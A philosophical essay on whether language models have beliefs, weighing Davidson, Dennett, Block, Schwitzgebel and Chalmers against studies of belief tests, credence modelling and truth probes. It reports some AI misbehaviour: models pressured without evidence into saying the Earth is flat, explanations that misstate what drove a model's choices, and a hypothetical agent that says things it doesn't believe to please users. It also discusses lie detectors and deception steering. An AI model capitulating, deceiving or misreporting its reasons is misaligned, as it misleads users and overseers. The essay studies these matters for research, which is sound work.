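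Davidson could answer that the infants aren't surprised in his sense. They may register a mismatch between what they expected and what they see without thinking of their expectation as false. The thermometer that checks itself against a cell of ice and water also registers a mismatch. So does the software that pre-trains a language model, using a calculation that doesn't require the concept of belief. It scores each prediction by −log₂ p, sometimes called surprisal, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/64, the surprisal is 6 bits.

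But this answer weakens part of the appeal of surprise, which was that it seemed observable in creatures that can't talk. If looking longer doesn't count, Davidson needs another way to tell surprise from merely registering a mismatch. He can't require the creature to say that it was wrong, because that would assume from the start that believers have a language.

Roskies's other objections also weaken Davidson's argument. It is hard to see how a creature could have beliefs about its beliefs unless it could already have beliefs. Triangulation doesn't obviously require words, since two creatures could react to an object and to each other without them. And to learn from another person's reactions that there is an objective world, someone must already treat that person as part of it. Recognizing that one's own view may be mistaken may well be an important achievement, but the argument doesn't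 show that every believer can do this.

### Do language models undertake commitments?

A chatbot can do much of what the parrot can't. It will usually say that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and it will give reasons for a claim when asked. It can also handle many combinations of claims that don't appear in its training text.

This supports the view that the chatbot has at least some of what Brandom requires of a speaker. He requires a practical ability to tell what follows from a claim and what would be evidence for it, but not feelings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, he says that explaining mental states by their role in a larger system is more promising for beliefs than for pains. Someone who accepts Brandom's view can't dismiss the chatbot merely because training produced its inferences, since training also produces a child's. She would have to find something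 missing in the inferences themselves or in how the chatbot uses them.

A model that works only with text can produce reasoning about red things, which the parrot can't do, but it may lack the parrot's ability to respond to them. Brandom holds that reports of one's surroundings are blind unless the speaker can draw inferences from them, and that inferences are empty without such reports. An assistant that processes images is in a better position, because it can classify a paint sample as red and then work out what follows.

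A different objection is that a chatbot can produce inferences without being committed to anything. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that a model's outputs function as claims in a conversation, but that the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, a model may apologise and correct itself, then make the same mistake in a new conversation. It may conclude that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in another, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Leighton thinks saved conversations don't solve this, because the model may repeat or disown an earlier statement depending on what fits the current context.

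The argument from new conversations is limited, because a model's forgetting might show that its commitments are short-lived rather than that it has none. A man with severe amnesia may forget tomorrow that he conceded a point today, but while the conversation lasts he can still make a claim, see that it conflicts with another and take it back. A more revealing test would be whether a model, within one long task, notices conflicts between its claims without prompting and revises the conclusions that depended on any claim it withdraws.

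Leighton would say that even perfect performance on such a test would show only sensitivity to norms, because being responsible for a claim requires self-consciousness. But this requirement goes beyond the practical ability Brandom describes. Someone who accepts Brandom's account can reasonably reject it without a further argument that commitment requires self-consciousness.

Brandom thinks commitments exist only if people treat one another as committed. Users already treat chatbots this way to some extent, by asking them for reasons and pointing out their contradictions. This treatment alone can't make a chatbot committed, because people could treat the parrot the same way and would be mistaken. Nothing the parrot did in response would amount to defending its claim or taking it back. A chatbot's responses sometimes do, so treating it as committed is at least less obviously a mistake.

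Suppose a hotel's AI booking assistant wrongly tells a guest that breakfast is included. The guest will complain to the hotel, which may have to honour the claim. The assistant may still have a commitment of its own, since a receptionist who said the same thing would also have committed the hotel, and she would still have to explain why she said it. But a receptionist can lose her reputation or her job, and normally cares about this, while it is hard to say what the assistant could lose. If being committed means having something at stake, today's models probably aren't committed to what they say. If it means only keeping track of one's claims and defending or withdrawing them as the reasons require, a model can be committed to the extent that it does this reliably.

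### Testing the concept of belief

Davidson's second premise suggests that we could find out whether language models have beliefs by testing whether they have the concept of belief. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues published a relevant set of test questions called KaBLE. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, describe the part about a user's own beliefs. It uses 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. The model reads "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer is always "Yes", because the question is about what the user believes. But Suzgun and colleagues found that even capable models answered "No" more often when X was false.

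At face value, this suggests that the models don't properly distinguish what a person believes from what is true. On Davidson's view, anything that can't make this distinction has no concept of belief, and so has no beliefs.

Nguyen and Salim tested whether the failure depends on the word "believe". They gave the questions to ten open-weight models, using 18 expressions. With "I believe", the models did 28 percentage points better on true statements than on false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models did 14 points worse on true statements. This pattern would be expected if the models often answered whether X is true rather than the question they were asked. When X is true, a model that makes this mistake will tend to say "No" to "Do I seriously doubt that X?"

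The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 43 per cent of the sample of responses that Nguyen and Salim analysed, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, 25 per cent of these responses were right, compared with 76 per cent of the others. Some feature of a question might cause both the fact-checking and the error, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table shows the percentage of right answers on false statements, averaged over the ten models.

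| The user's expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm a user's belief but confuse this task with checking a fact. This confusion probably explains much of the failure, since a single instruction removed so many of the errors. It may not explain all of it, because even when the instructions ruled out fact-checking, the models got about one in five false statements wrong with the four ordinary expressions of belief, and nearly two in five with "vaguely remember".

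Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce the confusion by weakening the influence, inside the model, of the words that stated the claim as the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy at judging the same kind of statement to be false fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so it hadn't simply become more likely to say "Yes". The other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, and they limited each question to a single exchange.

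On Davidson's account, neither passing nor failing this test would show much about whether a model has beliefs. A simple program could get a perfect score by detecting that the question repeats the statement and answering "Yes". Even a model that had the concept of belief wouldn't necessarily have beliefs, because Davidson's second premise makes the concept necessary for belief but not sufficient. Failure would count against a model only if the model couldn't distinguish what someone believes from what is true. A model that answers "No, because X is false" may only have misunderstood the question. It has at least treated the user's claim as something that can be false, which is part of what Davidson had in mind.

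The test also concerns the user's beliefs, while Davidson's argument starts from a person who discovers that he himself was wrong. A closer test would examine how a model reacts when one of its own assumptions fails. Suppose an assistant is writing a program on the assumption that a certain file exists, and finds that it doesn't. It could create the file and carry on, or it could recheck, unprompted, the earlier steps that relied on the same assumption, much as the man with the empty pocket might wonder whether he can still pay for the bus. The second reaction looks more like surprise. But a sceptic could say, as Davidson might have said about Wynn's infants, that the assistant has only registered a mismatch and responded to it in a sophisticated way. That objection works only if having the concept of belief requires more than behaving in such ways.

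## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Some philosophers think that to believe something is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in the right ways. On this view, a person differs from a thermostat only in degree, because her behaviour forms a much richer pattern. If they are right, researchers can find out whether a language model has beliefs by observing its behaviour. But this standard may be too easy to meet.

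### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The philosopher John Searle reports that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his own thermostat had, and McCarthy named three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is just right (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Hot Air*, 2024).

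McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. Thermostats are a very clear case, but ascribing beliefs to them is not very useful because anyone can see how they work. It is most useful for machines whose workings people only partly know.

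Suppose an airline's booking program refuses to sell seats on a half-empty plane. An engineer might guess that the program believes the flight is full, find where that belief is stored, and correct it without reading the rest of the code. She could simulate the whole program instead, but McCarthy points out that this may be far too slow. No finite number of simulations would give her a general statement either, such as that the program refuses a sale whenever it believes a flight is full.

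McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and refused to discuss the objection that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does something else. He thought that most machines of his day had no beliefs about beliefs, but didn't count this against their having beliefs. Davidson, who thought that every believer must have the concept of belief, would have disagreed.

Searle, best known for the Chinese room argument about understanding, thought that McCarthy was no longer talking about the mind. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. If a theory implies that thermostats do have beliefs, he took this to show that the theory is false, rather than to be a surprising discovery about thermostats.

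This is a strong complaint, but theories do sometimes overturn the facts they started from. Astronomy began with the observation that the Sun moves across the sky while the Earth stays still. Astronomers gave this up because the new theory explained so much, whereas the thermostat's three beliefs explain almost nothing.

### What a simpler description misses

The philosopher Daniel Dennett included this kind of explanatory work in his account of belief. Someone takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system when she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system believes something if treating it this way reliably predicts its behaviour in many circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein call this view interpretationism,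 and explain that it requires beliefs and desires to be attributed together, because nobody can tell what a system believes from its actions without some idea of what it is trying to achieve.

The obvious objection to the stance is that it works on everything. Dennett himself imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone knew that already. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires has to give predictions that a simpler description would miss. The description "it switches the heating on below 19 degrees" covers nearly everything about an ordinary thermostat. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player often can by assuming that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger.

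Dennett also noticed how little ties a thermostat's states to temperature. If someone connects the same switch to a float in a water tank, it will control the water level just as well. But if engineers improve the thermostat until it checks the weather forecast, detects when people are shivering and orders more fuel before a cold weekend, they would have to rebuild most of it to make it control a water tank. It is then less arbitrary to say that its states are about the warmth of a house. Dennett thought that the device does not suddenly begin to believe things at any point in this series of improvements.

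Dennett argued that beliefs are more than a shortcut for predictors who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from the positions of its particles. They would still miss something if they failed to see that a phone call, a letter and a nod to a colleague could all be ways of buying the same shares. The pattern these actions share exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

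### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to have the right pattern of behaviour but produces it in the wrong way. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one side replies sensibly to whatever the other types. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, but all the thinking took place when they wrote the list. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence.

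Dennett's answer about the lectern doesn't exclude this machine from having beliefs. No one could predict its replies by reading through the table, but we could predict them very well by treating the machine as someone who believes that Paris is in France.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If the person at the keyboard has a million sensible things to say at each turn and speaks 20 times, the table needs 10¹²⁰ branches, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An account of belief that works for everything that could physically exist is still useful. But this reply does not seem to save the stronger claim that believing just is behaving in certain ways. If two systems could in principle behave alike while only one had beliefs, then how a system produces its behaviour must matter too.

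A language model doesn't work like Block's machine. Even a network with a trillion weights has nowhere near enough room to store 10¹²⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its replies by some more general method. That method might not amount to believing, but the objection that everything clever about the table was done beforehand applies much less clearly to the model.

### Dispositions and experience

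Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that inner machinery doesn't matter in itself, a consequence that many people find hard to accept in Block's case. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever in the brain is responsible. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to recoil at the sight of them, and to think a little less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair.

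Recoiling is partly a feeling, and Schwitzgebel, unlike a pure behaviourist, counts such experiences as part of the pattern. A behaviourist has to say that a lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if, impossibly, it always acted exactly like a person. Schwitzgebel holds that anything without conscious experience is at best an in-between case of a believer.

He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, so he introduces the term "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences. (Brandom uses the same asterisk for the states of animals without language.) A language model has the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if, roughly:

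- it consistently says so when asked,
- it often says things that fit this when the matter comes up indirectly,
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing, and
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against the claim.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question. It first answered that the element was iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order, and concluded that the element was cobalt. He concluded that models of the time probably had no belief* about such matters, though they probably did about the capital of France. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the example is more useful for showing how to apply the conditions than where current models fail to meet them. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect an exact boundary. It is right to ascribe a belief*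 if the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that looks after a patient whose pills have been secretly moved. At pill time, the robot rolls to the usual drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has taken the pills. People will naturally say that it believed the pills were there. If such robots become common, he thinks, speakers will drop the asterisk and the meaning of "belief" will shift.

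### One number and sixteen answers

On Dennett's view, if a model has a belief about some matter, a guess about that belief based on some of its responses should predict its other responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this prediction on nine models with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's medical details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and considered which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

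For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses. Three were reports of how likely the thing was: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from five ranges of probability, and a choice from five phrases running from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was simply whether to do something, such as screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the same four choices in three ways. For example, the model might read that

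- it should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent,
- failing to screen a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or
- a bet pays 4 points if the patient is sick and costs 1 point if not.

Someone who cares only about the average outcome should say yes to all three if the probability is above 20 per cent and no to all three if it is below. At 20 per cent the bet breaks even, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

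Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1, which they call z, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. Nobody observes z directly. They inferred it from the responses, much as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from her answers. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, or credence, that the patient is sick. When the model reports a probability, the report varies randomly around z. The chance that it says yes to a decision is given by

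logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), with b > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are fixed for each question. Suppose that for the 20 per cent question a is 4.16 and b is 3. The model will then say yes about 8 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 98 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. A larger b would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

They estimated the constants on some of the cases and tested them on others. In each test case, they inferred z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the reports. For the most capable models, when a model responded differently to two cases, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted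 for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses (R²). They were much less accurate for weaker models.

These results could easily have been different. If a model had reacted mainly to the wording of each question, Smolin and Wilder could have learned little about its decisions from its reports. If its answers had depended on several unrelated things, a second hidden number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. For the best models, the method also worked on a way of presenting the choice, or a whole domain, that they had left out when estimating the constants.

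The best models' reports of probability were good evidence of z. A single number from the model had over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all its other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision, so their decisions varied with z but didn't follow the stated rule. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

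The study is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do. It doesn't settle what belief is, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. An old-fashioned risk calculator might work out a patient's risk from her age and blood pressure and compare it with whatever threshold the question implies. That one number would predict all its responses perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. Unlike the calculator, a single language model passed the tests in three unrelated domains, working from ordinary written descriptions. But each test concerned only one proposition, so the study didn't show the kind of connection that is present in Schwitzgebel's dungarees example and missing from the calculator, such as whether a model that thinks a patient has kidney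 disease will also avoid recommending a drug that harms the kidneys.

### Giving way under pressure

Smolin and Wilder's models answered questions without being pressed towards any answer, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with the models they tested. People give up some beliefs easily. Someone who hears that her friend has left Germany stops believing that the friend is there. Other beliefs support so much else that giving them up would mean rethinking a great deal, and people hold on to them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Sokol and colleagues call these core beliefs, and looked for them in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

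The experiment used five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user first contradicted a claim, and the model disagreed. The user then pressed the model without offering specific evidence. In one conversation, the user got the model to agree that they were friends and said that friends must trust each other. Some models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In another, the user pointed out that the model couldn't personally check its scientific sources, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually wrote that the Earth is flat.

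Some of the newer models kept their answers for longer, but Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models abandoned the tested claims or suspended judgement on them. By Schwitzgebel's last condition, this counts against belief*, because the models changed their answers without receiving evidence against them.

It is less clear how much this counts. Sokol and colleagues searched for conversations that would change a model's answer, so their examples show that this can happen, not that it usually does. They also don't claim that the models have no core beliefs. And a person who tells a persistent friend that the Earth is flat may only be trying to end the argument. We can find out by looking at what else she does. If the model that wrote "The Earth is flat" would still, in the same conversation, plan a flight over the Arctic as the shortest route from London to Tokyo, then only one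 of its dispositions has changed. If it replanned the route, its earlier answer that the Earth is round would be harder to call a belief.

### Reasons and rules

People who believe something can usually state it, and they act on it. In two lines of work, researchers have questioned whether language models' choices similarly match what they say.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety and durability, and neither option was better on all four. Freedman and Toni used a model's choices to estimate a weight for each attribute, then multiplied that weight by the difference between the two options' ratings to find how strongly the attribute favoured one option. If efficacy favours drug A by 1.6, durability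 favours it by 0.3, and safety favours drug B by 1.2, the model should choose A, mainly because of efficacy.

The estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But the attribute that the models said had mattered most matched the one implied by the weights only 61 per cent of the time. This isn't very impressive, because a guess among the attributes that favour the chosen option would often be right. The models weren't naming attributes at random, though. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models gave border thickness as their reason in about 0.2 per cent of cases.

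The weights are only estimates, so errors in them may explain some of the disagreement. The result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that good models can report how likely they take something to be. Reporting a belief is a different ability from identifying which consideration led to a choice, and people are often poor at the second. Someone who misjudges why she prefers a drug can still have an opinion about which drug is better. The mismatch is better evidence against trusting the models' explanations than against ascribing beliefs to them.

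Broersen (2025) makes a more sweeping argument in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, that what chatbots tell us is never the basis for how they behave. In Broersen's example, a chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly, including the obscure ones, but may suddenly make an illegal move during a game. On this view, when a chatbot's statements and behaviour agree, it is because the people who wrote the training text knew the rules and followed them, and the model has learned both patterns separately.

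Broersen supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose we trained a model on books that state the rules of chess wrongly but report games in which every move is legal. The model would recite the false rules and play by the real ones, and nothing in it would register a conflict. Broersen argues that because text prediction allows this, no amount of further training on text can create the missing connection, and such training can only hide its absence.

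The thought experiment shows that training on text doesn't guarantee a connection between what a model says and what it does, but ordinary training may still produce one. People can show the same mismatch. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition but keep doing it all their lives, though they act on most of what they believe.

Smolin and Wilder's main results can't settle the matter, because the models gave their reports and decisions in response to separate questions, and Broersen could say that both came from the same patterns in the text. In a more relevant experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and then generated many continuations of each. Answers that followed the same reasoning resembled each other more than answers that followed different reasoning,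 and reports generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece. What a model had written therefore affected what it did next. This is hard to reconcile with Broersen's claim that there is never a connection between the two, although the connection can still fail, as it does in the illegal chess moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act. They don't consider the lack of a body a serious obstacle, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. They also take seriously coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when something fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to do. But the user supplies the goals, an agent often starts each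 session with no memory of the last, and small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, and judge the evidence inconclusive.

### Which thing is the believer?

Some of the instability may come from attributing beliefs to the wrong thing. Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her meeting is on Thursday, and Omar tells the same model in another conversation that his is on Tuesday. Each asks when to book a train and gets sensible advice. If the network is the believer, it seems to have no settled view about when "the user's meeting" is. This instability disappears if each conversation has its own believer.

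Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, as one reply to the problem, that a chatbot can act as different agents in different conversations. Someone who gets a poem from it on Monday and plays chess with it on Tuesday has, in effect, dealt with two agents, and the second wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the reply that a single agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, is present throughout and says things it doesn't believe when this serves the goal. The second reply is riskier because almost any pattern of answers would fit it unless one can say independently what the agent believes.

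The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This entity would presumably last longer if the assistant carried notes from one conversation to the next.

A third candidate is the persona, or character, that a model takes on. If a user asks a chatbot to play a Victorian doctor who thinks that bad air causes cholera, the doctor's remarks consistently follow from that belief. Once the game is over, the assistant will say that bacteria cause it. Ascribing both beliefs to the conversation as a whole would make it contradict itself. It seems more natural to say that the assistant is pretending and that the doctor is a fictional character, at least while the assistant's own views still affect what it does, for example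 by leading it to stop the game if the user becomes ill.

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with pieces of reasoning, an average of about half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning it was continuing from. So conversations with the same network can come to have different beliefs, in the sense that different numbers predict what they do. But reasoning from one conversation still helped to predict answers in another, presumably because the network supplies much that they share. There may be no single right level at which to attribute beliefs, since the network is a good candidate for holding the belief that Paris is in France, while the conversation is a better one for the belief that Maya's meeting is on Thursday.

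Changes in a model's answers between conversations count against the claim that the network has beliefs, but not against the claim that a single conversation does. Sokol and colleagues' models changed their answers within one conversation, so those changes count against belief even if we treat the conversation as the believer.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" so that people can discuss this without first agreeing on what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or a commitment to the truth, can therefore agree that a travel assistant quasi-believes that its user lives in Leeds, and predict that it will suggest trains from there.

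The term "quasi-belief" is easy to misuse. Saying that language models have quasi-beliefs leaves open whether they also have beliefs, but saying that they have only quasi-beliefs rules this out, and needs an argument. An interpretationist would reject the second claim because she thinks there is nothing more to believing than having quasi-beliefs. The term also covers very different things. A thermostat might have quasi-beliefs too, depending on how strict the interpretation is, and calling a model's state a quasi-belief doesn't tell us how stable the state is or how much else it affects.

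Capable language models have quasi-beliefs on the matters that Smolin and Wilder tested. Whether these are beliefs depends on what else believing requires, and one possible requirement concerns how a system arrives at its answers. Block's machine looks up its answers in a table. If it has every quasi-belief that a person has and still believes nothing, then what it lacks must lie in how it arrives at its answers, which no record of those answers could reveal.

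## Belief as a state inside the system

Anyone who thinks Block's machine can talk sensibly about Paris without believing anything will probably say it lacks the right kind of inner state. On this view, to believe that Paris is in France is to have an internal representation of Paris as being in France that plays a certain causal role. Seeing a map or hearing a teacher can produce the representation, which then combines with other beliefs to produce new ones and guides action. If Maya has this representation and wants to visit Paris, she will look for trains to France. Her wish to be in Paris also involves a representation, but one with a different causal role, which makes the wish a desire rather than a belief.

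Herrmann and Levinstein look for something similar in language models, a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and whose tags the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output. They look inside the model partly because they doubt that the usual ways of eliciting beliefs will work. An economist can ask someone for her credence x that it will rain, and pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She maximises her expected payment by reporting her real credence. Nobody can pay a language model, though Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that asking about imaginary bets is more informative than one might expect. But researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

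### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for a representation of truth with a linear probe. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect labelled sentences, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last word. In these models, a word's activations depend only on that word and the words before it, so only the last word's can reflect the whole sentence. The result is a list of thousands of numbers.
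3. Find a direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this by subtracting the average of the false sentences' activations from the average of the true ones'.
4. Test the direction on sentences that played no part in finding it, preferably about a different subject.

Suppose each sentence had only two activations, which averaged (3, 2) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). To score a new sentence, the probe multiplies its activations by 2 and 1 and adds the results. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5, so the probe classifies any sentence that scores higher as true. A sentence with activations (2.5, 1) scores 6 and is classified as true. Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until it predicts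 the labels as well as possible, and turns the score into a probability.

A complicated probe might learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the network. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a check for this, applied to a probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's activations as the model worked through multiple-choice questions. The probe reached 88 per cent accuracy, while an identical probe trained on random labels reached 28 per cent. A linear probe reached 32 per cent, so when a simple probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form the probe can't read.

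### Information the network may not use

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. It infers that when a model gives a wrong answer, it may already have determined the truth in its early or middle layers.

This goes beyond what the probe can establish, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it writes. A classifier trained on brain scans might estimate people's ages very accurately, but this wouldn't show that people's brains use the features it detects to work out how old they are.

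Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing it, which is called steering. In the example with two numbers, adding (2, 1) to the average for false sentences turns (1, 1) into (3, 2), the average for true sentences. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false and compared the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False" before and after steering. If moving the activations of "Paris is in France" towards falsehood systematically makes the model answer "False", the direction has some causal role.

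A direction that classifies sentences well may be poor at steering a model's behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two directions for deception, one found from averages and one by logistic regression. At strengths of −2 and +2, the direction from averages changed the measured output by −0.23 and +1.53, as expected if it controlled the behaviour. The logistic regression direction raised the output both times, by 0.37 and 0.13. A classifier only needs to find some difference between two groups, and that difference may not affect the network's behaviour.

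Successful steering may show little about belief if the model's only task is to say "True" or "False". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. A model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper. But this prediction depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs. A model trying to get its user wet would also benefit from true beliefs about umbrellas, but would give the opposite advice.

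### The first truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on Facebook's model OPT 6.7b, using small neural networks rather than single directions. They wrote or collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects, then trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes did fairly well, which seemed to suggest that they had found something general about truth.

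Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The probes had been right about ordinary scientific facts 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, they were right 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. If the probes had ignored the word "doesn't", they should have been right about 18 per cent of the time, since every correct verdict on an original sentence would become a mistake. So they may have responded to negation a little, but not nearly enough. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

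Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that if a probe reads truth, the probability it gives to a claim and the probability it gives to the claim's negation should add up to 1:

P(the claim) + P(its negation) = 1

A probe could satisfy this condition by giving 0.5 to every sentence, so Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident. Their method can find a candidate for truth without anyone knowing which sentences are true, but it can also find other things. A probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would satisfy the condition perfectly. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to remove that difference, but a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also come close to satisfying the condition, and adjusting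 for "not" wouldn't rule it out. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile as well.

*Still no lie detector for LLMs* summarises work on probes that may have failed because they read the wrong layers. They read the last layer of a 60-layer model and two others near the end, and a reader of the summary objected that middle layers deal more with abstract features and late layers more with individual tokens. The results from Llama-3-8B fit this objection, because truth was harder for a linear probe to read in its later layers. Model size may also matter. According to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, further experiments for *The Geometry of Truth* compared versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and probes seemed to generalise better in the larger ones. The failures of 2023 are therefore good evidence against those probes, but weak evidence that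 the models had no representation of truth.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers needed a better idea of what they were looking for. They proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be right. Part of the reason for ascribing beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely do that. An interpreter of an unknown language also starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. But a model trained only on a consistent library of forged books could have a representation that met the other three criteria and was wrong about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that a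 model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. A person brought up on the same books would surely have beliefs, so accuracy seems to be evidence that researchers have found beliefs, rather than part of what a belief is.

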